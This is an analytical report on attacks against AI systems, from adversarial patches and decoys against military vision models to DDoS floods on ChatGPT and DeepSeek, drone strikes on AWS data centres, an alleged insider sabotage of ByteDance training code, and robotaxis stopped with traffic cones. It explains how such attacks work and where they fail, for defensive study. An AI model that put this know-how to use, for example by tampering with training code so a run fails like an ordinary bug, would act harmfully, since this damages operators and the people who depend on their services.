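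The evidence that the attack is impractical is much stronger, at least for a moving vehicle seen from high up. However, the study left out decoys, partly because its sponsor preferred to focus on hiding. Decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections, much as false alarms overwhelm network analysts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, since a printed patch does not fool radar. They warn against a simple majority vote and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and discarded the record of her previous movements each time.

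### Patches that hide vehicles and aircraft

Academic results look much more alarming. Adhikari and colleagues, a Dutch team that included the defence ministry, pasted patches onto aerial images of aircraft and measured the detector's average precision, counting its detections on the unaltered images as 100%.

| Patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, one-fifth of its width and length | 52.3% | 5.6% |
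| On the aircraft, one-tenth of its width and length | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, one-fifth of its width and length | 99.0% | 83.3% |

On a bomber about 50 metres across, the two patch sizes would be about 10 by 10 metres and 5 by 5 metres, which is feasible for a parked aircraft. But the team knew the detector's internals and never printed a patch.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches about 1.2 metres long on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from 40 metres up a building and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence that an object was present fell by between 25% and 80%, according to the detailed results (the text gives a maximum of 85%). With a detection threshold of 0.5, an object with an initial confidence of 0.9 would still be detected after a 25% fall, to 0.68, but not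 after an 80% fall, to 0.18.

Du and colleagues prepared their patches very differently from RAND, which may explain why their results seem to contradict RAND's drone test. They optimised each patch on images of the street or car park where they would use it, at roughly the size it would appear. One of RAND's patches would have covered 48 metres of ground in the satellite images used to design it, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. In one digital example, shrinking the patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect.

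RAND's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a well-prepared attacker could do from a known height, but better evidence about wartime attacks, where the attacker rarely knows the height, angle or detector in advance.

The 11 physical results in Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the table cites, so they do not independently confirm the success on real cars. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, optimised patches on car roofs cut the detector's score from 56.2% to 6.0%, but random patterns of the same size cut it to 20.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof with something unusual, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

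A patch can also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) found that patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles underneath. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful, it lost much of its effect.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, describes patterns in ordinary camouflage colours designed to make people harder for AI to detect. On computer-generated people wearing the patterns, a detector's average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.26 at best. When the patterns were pasted as patches onto photographs of real people, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.39 at best. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so mud or fading might do the same to a real uniform. The researchers have not yet tested printed fabric.

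Some "real-world" tests are also less realistic than they sound. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24-scale model cars about 20 centimetres long.

Ordinary camouflage may be enough to confuse target recognition. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected photographs of seven types of military vehicle under nets, branches and special covers. In close-ups taken from the ground, the vehicles were still clearly visible, but the covers hid the details that distinguish similar types.

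### GARD and SABER

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these attacks. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was created to develop defences against many kinds of attack, including ones not known in advance. DARPA (2019) justified the programme with the example of the stop-sign stickers, and wrote that in a real attack the car would accelerate through the sign. The later tests on commercial cars give good reason to doubt this prediction.

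GARD's main public results are tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD helped develop. RAND's researchers used the library to make their patches. In March 2024, DARPA passed GARD's defences to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

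The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, to find their weaknesses. DARPA says most demonstrations so far were in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model, so the findings may not reflect military operations. RAND had made a similar criticism.

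SABER covers models that classify or detect things, not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It also counts tampering with the computer that runs a model as a valid attack. This is sensible because a real enemy would not limit itself to adversarial patches. By late 2026, DARPA had apparently published no attack success rates from SABER, and it may never publish any, because an enemy would learn from them which attacks work.

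### Jamming and decoys

The most common electronic attacks in the war in Ukraine are against radio signals. Ignoring antennas and terrain, the strength of a jammer's signal relative to the true one is

(*P*ⱼ / *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)²

where *P*ⱼ and *P*ₛ are the power of the jammer and of the true transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₛ are their distances from the receiver. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away. At equal power, a jammer 20 kilometres away would be a million times stronger.

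Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells in Ukraine fell from an initial 70% to 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. These figures are second-hand, but even a much smaller fall would be serious. The jamming made the shell's receiver lose the satellite signal and did not deceive any learned software.

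Spoofing sends false positions to a navigation receiver and does not target a learned model. Ukraine's air force regularly reports Russian drones that disappeared without being shot down, and credits electronic warfare for many of them. Its totals include cheap imitation drones, some of which may have run out of fuel.

Decoys can deceive people as easily as they deceive software. In August 2022, the Washington Post, citing Ukrainian officials, reported that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had reportedly filmed the copies and passed on their positions. If so, the decoys probably fooled the people who watched the video, though nobody outside Russia can check what software they used.

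### Tyres on bombers

The closest case to a battlefield attack on machine vision is Russia's placing of car tyres on its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that a commercial satellite photographed tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 at Engels air base on 28 August 2023. DroneXL (2024) reported in October that bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

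Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on an aircraft's wings would give many computer vision models "difficulty identifying that that's a plane", The Defense Post reported. The War Zone treated this as confirmation of what the tyres were for, though Moore did not report that any weapon had missed because of them.

The seeker may not use a learned model at all. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres break up the aircraft's infrared outline and so confuse missiles that compare the scene with a stored image. A simple form of this comparison calculates the correlation between the two:

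*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the brightness of pixel *i* in the stored and live images, and *ā* and *b̄* are the averages. A perfect match gives *r* = 1. Tyres that are warmer or cooler than the wing change some of the live pixels, which can push *r* below the level the missile needs. Calculating *r* involves no training, so the tyres could work without deceiving any AI.

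The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* gives a similar explanation for dark paint on Russian warships in the Black Sea. In both cases, the photographs show what Russia did, but its purpose in doing so is an inference.

SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that it is unknown whether the tyres work. They did not save the bombers that Ukrainian drones hit in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, but the attack was a poor test because people steered many of the drones by video. Ukraine's security service said that software took over when some drones lost the signal, but that these drones then followed planned routes.

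### From jamming to autonomy, and back to deception

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to put more software on drones. A drone attacking a vehicle 5 kilometres from its operator may come within 100 metres of a jammer on that vehicle. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so at equal transmitting power the jammer's signal is then 2,500 times as strong as the operator's. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds, when the target is already in view. If the operator has marked the target before then, software on the drone can follow it without a link.

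Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of successful drone attacks in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures did not come from a controlled trial, and drones with better software may also have had better crews. Fibre-optic cable also counters jamming and keeps a person in control, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

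An autonomous drone is harder to jam, but the enemy can attack its perception. If the drone loses its target behind smoke and then locks onto something similar, no operator can correct the mistake. RAND's strongest argument applies less to such a drone, because the drone flies close enough for a patch of ordinary size to fill much of the image. An enemy who captures one may be able to copy its model and prepare a white-box attack.

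Changes in apparent size would still be a serious problem for adversarial patches. As a drone approaches from 200 metres to 20 metres away, the target becomes ten times as wide in the image, and some patches stop working when their apparent size changes by a tenth. A full-size decoy looks right at every distance and also fools people, so it is probably the better investment. A thermal camera would expose a cold decoy, but not a heated one. Designers can also make the drone abandon its attack when its sensors disagree, but an enemy could then stop an attack by causing a disagreement.

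### Secrecy and propaganda

Secrecy probably hides some successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that retraining can usually protect a model against a known adversarial example, so an army with a working adversarial patch would want to keep it secret. The victim would not want to reveal the weakness either. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for military systems than it would be for commercial cars. RAND used public models and data, and secret models may be easier or harder to fool.

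Publicity biases the evidence towards exaggeration. Drone makers have an interest in describing simple tracking as AI, and officials in overstating how many missiles their decoys attracted. Satellite photographs bias the evidence towards measures visible from space, such as tyres, over changes to software. To establish that an attack deceived a learned model, investigators would need the weapon's own images and the model's outputs. Only the weapon's owner is likely to have these, and the explosion often destroys them.

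## Recorded attacks on AI companies, data centres and robotaxis

Attacks on commercial AI services are harder to hide than attacks on weapons because customers notice when a service stops, but the cause of the outage is often much less clear.

### Floods against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, failed on and off for much of the day. OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), lists events in Pacific time. Engineers started investigating at 12:03 and installed a fix at 12:41, but by 17:23 they were seeing outages again. At 19:49 the company attributed the outages to abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, about 25 hours after opening it. The service worked for part of that time, and OpenAI did not give the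 total downtime.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* describes two earlier outages that week, a partial one of about two and a half hours on 7 November and a major one of nearly two hours early on 8 November. According to The Stack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested that unexpectedly high interest in new services had caused the week's failures. That was a reasonable guess, since a successful launch can look like a denial-of-service attack. When ChatGPT first appeared, OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake and taken real users for an attack.

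A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility at 15:05 on 8 November, almost five hours before OpenAI mentioned an attack. The early claim was weak evidence by itself, because anyone could already see that ChatGPT was failing. The group also sold its attack tools, so every claim was also an advertisement. As proof, it usually posted reports from Check Host, a website that tests whether a service responds. Such a report shows that a service was unreachable at one moment, but not why or for how long. The group posted one after what it called a 30-second test on PayPal.

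Much better evidence came 11 months later, in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer* (2024), an indictment that charges two Sudanese brothers with conspiracy. It alleges that the group used its own server to attack OpenAI on 7 and 8 November. This allegation is not a court's finding, but if it is true, the flood may explain all three outages. The indictment mentions screenshots of the server's logs for several other victims, but not for OpenAI.

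The indictment also cast doubt on The Stack's description of Anonymous Sudan as a Russian group. Prosecutors saw no sign of outside financial support, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The newspaper described a handful of people with few resources, who got much of their computing capacity by defrauding cloud companies. They did not need to know anything about OpenAI's models or send compute-heavy prompts to disrupt ChatGPT.

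The same indictment lists a denial-of-service attack on the API of Grok, a rival chatbot, in January 2024, but does not describe its effect. It also alleges that a month later the group attacked a Los Angeles hospital, which temporarily had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted new registrations on 27 January 2025 and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". Existing users could still log in. The Chinese security company QiAnXin later described floods of traffic that came from networks of hijacked devices and changed method over several days. Chinese media reported that the attacking addresses were in the United States, but the address of a hijacked device does not reveal who controls it. DeepSeek named no culprit. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so the attack coincided with a rush of new users, and the public evidence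 does not separate the effects of the two.

Broader measurements come mostly from companies that sell protection against attacks. Cloudflare, one of the largest, reported that flood traffic against generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025, though a percentage is hard to interpret without the starting volume. Security companies profit if floods seem common and severe, and they see only their own customers' traffic. Much of what they count is traffic they blocked, which may have harmed nobody. But few others can compare attacks across many victims, so their figures are a useful rough guide to trends.

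### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The drone strikes of March 2026 did far more damage than any of these floods. The United States and Israel bombed Iran on 28 February. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

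The explosions caused only part of the damage. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes an AWS statement about structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. After the first reported hit, in the UAE, the authorities cut the site's power because of the fire. Several server racks and cooling systems were also damaged. A weapon that hits a small part of a data centre can therefore stop much more of it, because the response to a fire can cut power and cause water damage.

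AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The UAE region has three. The table shows what happened to each zone there and to the Bahrain region as a whole.

| Location | March 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Running, with some services indirectly affected | Affected; recovery continuing |
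| UAE, zone 2 | Struck and offline | Data stored only here permanently lost |
| UAE, zone 3 | Struck and offline | Recovery continuing |
| Bahrain | One zone offline after a nearby strike | Whole region offline since April; data stored only here permanently lost |

TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 AWS services went down, including virtual servers, file storage and databases. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, AWS prioritised its main storage service and one of its databases because many other services depend on them. Three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem had disruptions.

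The attribution here is unusually strong because AWS confirmed the cause and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack. The motive is less certain. The Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs US military workloads there, but AWS would not comment on that claim, and TechTarget reports a different justification, a cloud contract that Amazon and Google have with the Israeli government and military. The Bahrain site was also the only one the drones did not hit directly. The Guards may have missed, or chosen their explanation afterwards.

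A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributes the April failure to another drone strike. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also mentions a later attack with cruise missiles, after which Iranian state media claimed that the site had been "destroyed". State media in a country at war are a poor source for that claim, though AWS's own account also describes serious damage.

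On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover the lost data. It promised an update on restoring the UAE region "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Why three zones were not enough

AWS admitted that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Zones protect well against faults that strike one at a time. Suppose that each zone has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, and that some single event, such as a war, has a probability *c* of disabling all of them. With *k* zones, the probability that all fail is

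*c* + (1 − *c*)·*pᵏ*

If *p* is 1% and *c* is zero, the probability that two zones fail together is 0.01%. If *c* is 0.1%, it rises to 0.11%. With a third zone, the probability that all three fail together is still about 0.10%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. After a certain point, putting a copy in another country helps much more than adding a zone in the same country.

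In practice, zones also depend on each other in smaller ways. Nobody reported a strike on the UAE's first zone in March, but some of its services were disrupted, and AWS still listed the zone as affected in September.

### From cloud sites to AI campuses

The damaged sites were general cloud data centres, and the customers named in these reports were mostly banks and other businesses, not AI developers. An AI model running on the same servers would have stopped just as the banks' software did. The strikes are more relevant to the next generation of sites, which concentrate far more expensive equipment in one place.

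In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi as a potential target. The campus's first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops and that Iran has already attacked.

The original plan put the whole campus on 26 square kilometres. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. The most sensitive data might be stored underground or inside mountains. All of this comes from anonymous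 sources. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Splitting the campus into ten equal sites would limit the loss from one successful strike to a tenth of the capacity, but it would also leave ten sites to defend. It suits inference better than training, because sites can answer users' requests independently, while distance would slow the constant exchange of results between chips in a large training run. A developer can limit the loss of training progress by regularly saving a copy of the partly trained model in another country. After a strike, it would lose only the work done since the last copy, but it would also have to find replacement chips, which would probably be the bigger problem.

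### An intern accused of sabotaging training

Walls and air defences don't protect against insiders. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with model training in a research project. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code.

Social media posts claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products, including its large language models, were unaffected. The public record is mostly one side's accusations, and the true cost is unknown because ByteDance had good reason to play down the harm and the anonymous posters had no obligation to be accurate.

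The case is still important because it differs from the poisoning experiments, in which an attacker plants examples in training data and hopes they survive filtering. An employee who can change the training code doesn't have to touch the data, and can make a run fail in ways that look like ordinary bugs. Researchers expect experiments to fail, so they may spend weeks looking for their own mistake. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code, and recording who made each one, would help more here than any filtering of the data.

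### Cones, bookings and a power cut

Stopping a robotaxi has required even less skill. In a July 2023 protest, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. A car with a cone on it stopped until somebody removed the cone. The group published videos and encouraged others to join in, shortly before a state regulator voted on whether to let both companies expand. The regulator approved the expansion in August.

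Robotaxis stop when someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet. The attack is hard to prevent because stopping for an unexplained object is sensible, and a car programmed to keep driving with a cone on its bonnet might also fail to stop for a person. Each cone stopped only one car, so the effect was small, but a stopped car can still block a bus or a fire engine.

The second case was a prank described in 2025 by Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, in which about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. He called it a DDoS attack, which is a fair comparison because each booking was a valid request and only the combination caused trouble. He said Waymo then stopped pick-ups in the surrounding blocks until the next morning. This contained the problem but also denied service to anyone else who wanted a ride there. Limiting how many cars can head for one street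 would be less disruptive.

The most disruptive of the three incidents was a power cut that involved no attacker. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

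Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late. The company also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so the driving software could often handle them.

A queue like this grows quickly. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 30 arrive, 200 cars will be waiting after 10 minutes, and the next one will wait 20 minutes for its answer. The remote check worked well as a safety measure for isolated problems but became a bottleneck when every car had the same problem. Deliberately cutting the power to the traffic lights could have had the same effect, and an observer on the street could not have known it was deliberate.

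### Three chatbots fail on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, from three competing companies, all failed within about 80 minutes of each other. The outages are a good test case for judging a suspicious coincidence. Times in the table are Pacific time.

| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
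| Grok (SpaceXAI) | about 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | about 7:43 | 8:17, followed by a second period of errors | A routing error |

The explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and most of the clock times come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. ITPro gives 9:15 as the time OpenAI resolved its last problems, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55.

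No one publicly identified a denial-of-service attack as the common cause of the ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini outages, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. People had suspected an attack or a common supplier, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages.

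A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in the Memphis area, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the outage there. This would not explain the ChatGPT outage, but some users suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ChatGPT failed last, which is consistent with that suggestion.

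Some rough arithmetic shows how much the Memphis link would matter. Suppose that each company has *n* = 20 outages a year at random times, each lasting *d* = 2 hours, in a year of *T* = 8,760 hours. Given an outage of Grok,

chance that ChatGPT's outage overlaps it = 2*nd* / *T* ≈ 1 in 110

chance that ChatGPT's and Claude's all overlap with it = 3*n*²*d*² / *T*² ≈ 1 in 16,000

If a problem in Memphis brought down both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's failure needs a further explanation, and coincidence becomes much more plausible. The real odds of a coincidence are probably higher than 1 in 110, because outages tend to happen on working days, when traffic is high and engineers are making changes. The timing is therefore poor evidence of an attack, and OpenAI's routing error may have been unrelated to the other two outages.

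Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември*, a later Bulgarian article that draws on Wired and The Register, found no evidence that the failures were connected. None of the companies has published a detailed account of the cause. The failures are best classified as "cause partly explained, no attack established". That classification should stay open to revision, because the strongest evidence about the 2023 flood took almost a year to appear.

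### What the records leave out

Companies decide how much to reveal about an outage, and "infrastructure issue" could describe anything from a failed cable to sabotage. A company may hide an attack to avoid encouraging imitators, or blame one because that is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. Anonymous Sudan complained about this lack of disclosure in 2023, when it vowed to make OpenAI admit that an attack had caused its outage.

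Counts of user complaints have different faults. Downdetector, a website that collects them, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT on 3 September, the most in over a year. This measures how many people complained rather than how many lost service. Complaints about Google's Gemini also rose, although Google never confirmed a general outage. Some people may have blamed the wrong product or assumed that every chatbot was down.

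The largest gap in these records is integrity attacks. All the cases above except ByteDance's became public because something visibly stopped, which an integrity attack avoids. Attackers probably do prefer crude disruption, as the records suggest, but the records would look much the same if a few subtle attacks had succeeded.

### What backups, second regions and fallback models achieved

Most AWS customers in the Gulf got their operations running again in other regions, using backups or data that they could still copy. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a defence worked, but it protected only customers who had a usable copy elsewhere or made one in time. AWS told its customers in March to back up their data immediately, but this was too late for data in rooms that had already burnt out or flooded.

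A backup saves the data, but to keep the service running, a customer needs a second region with software ready to take over, which costs more. For AI services, that region also needs suitable chips, which may be scarce when many customers move at once. Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders, as TechTarget points out. A bank or hospital may then have to choose between breaking the law and keeping both copies within range of the same missiles. Governments could solve this by agreeing in advance on where such data may go in an emergency.

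Some of the advice in that article deserves the same caution as Cloudflare's figures. The founder of Spacecoin, for example, recommends decentralised networks that operate from space. Satellite links might keep a site connected if cables fail, but they could not have restored a destroyed server.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that businesses should prepare for chatbot outages by using several models, with a fallback for each. This is good advice, but a model and its fallback can fail at the same time. On 3 September, Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, had problems that it blamed on simultaneous failures of Claude and Grok. A second supplier adds little protection if both suppliers rent the same building. If the theory about ChatGPT is right, a fallback may also fail because too many users switch to it at once.

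Customers can't easily check for such shared dependencies, because AI companies rarely disclose which data centre serves which model. A business that needs uninterrupted answers should therefore have at least one fallback that it controls. A smaller model on a hospital's own computers may be less accurate, and staff would have to test it before relying on it, but it would keep working through a denial-of-service attack on the hospital's AI supplier or a fire in Memphis.
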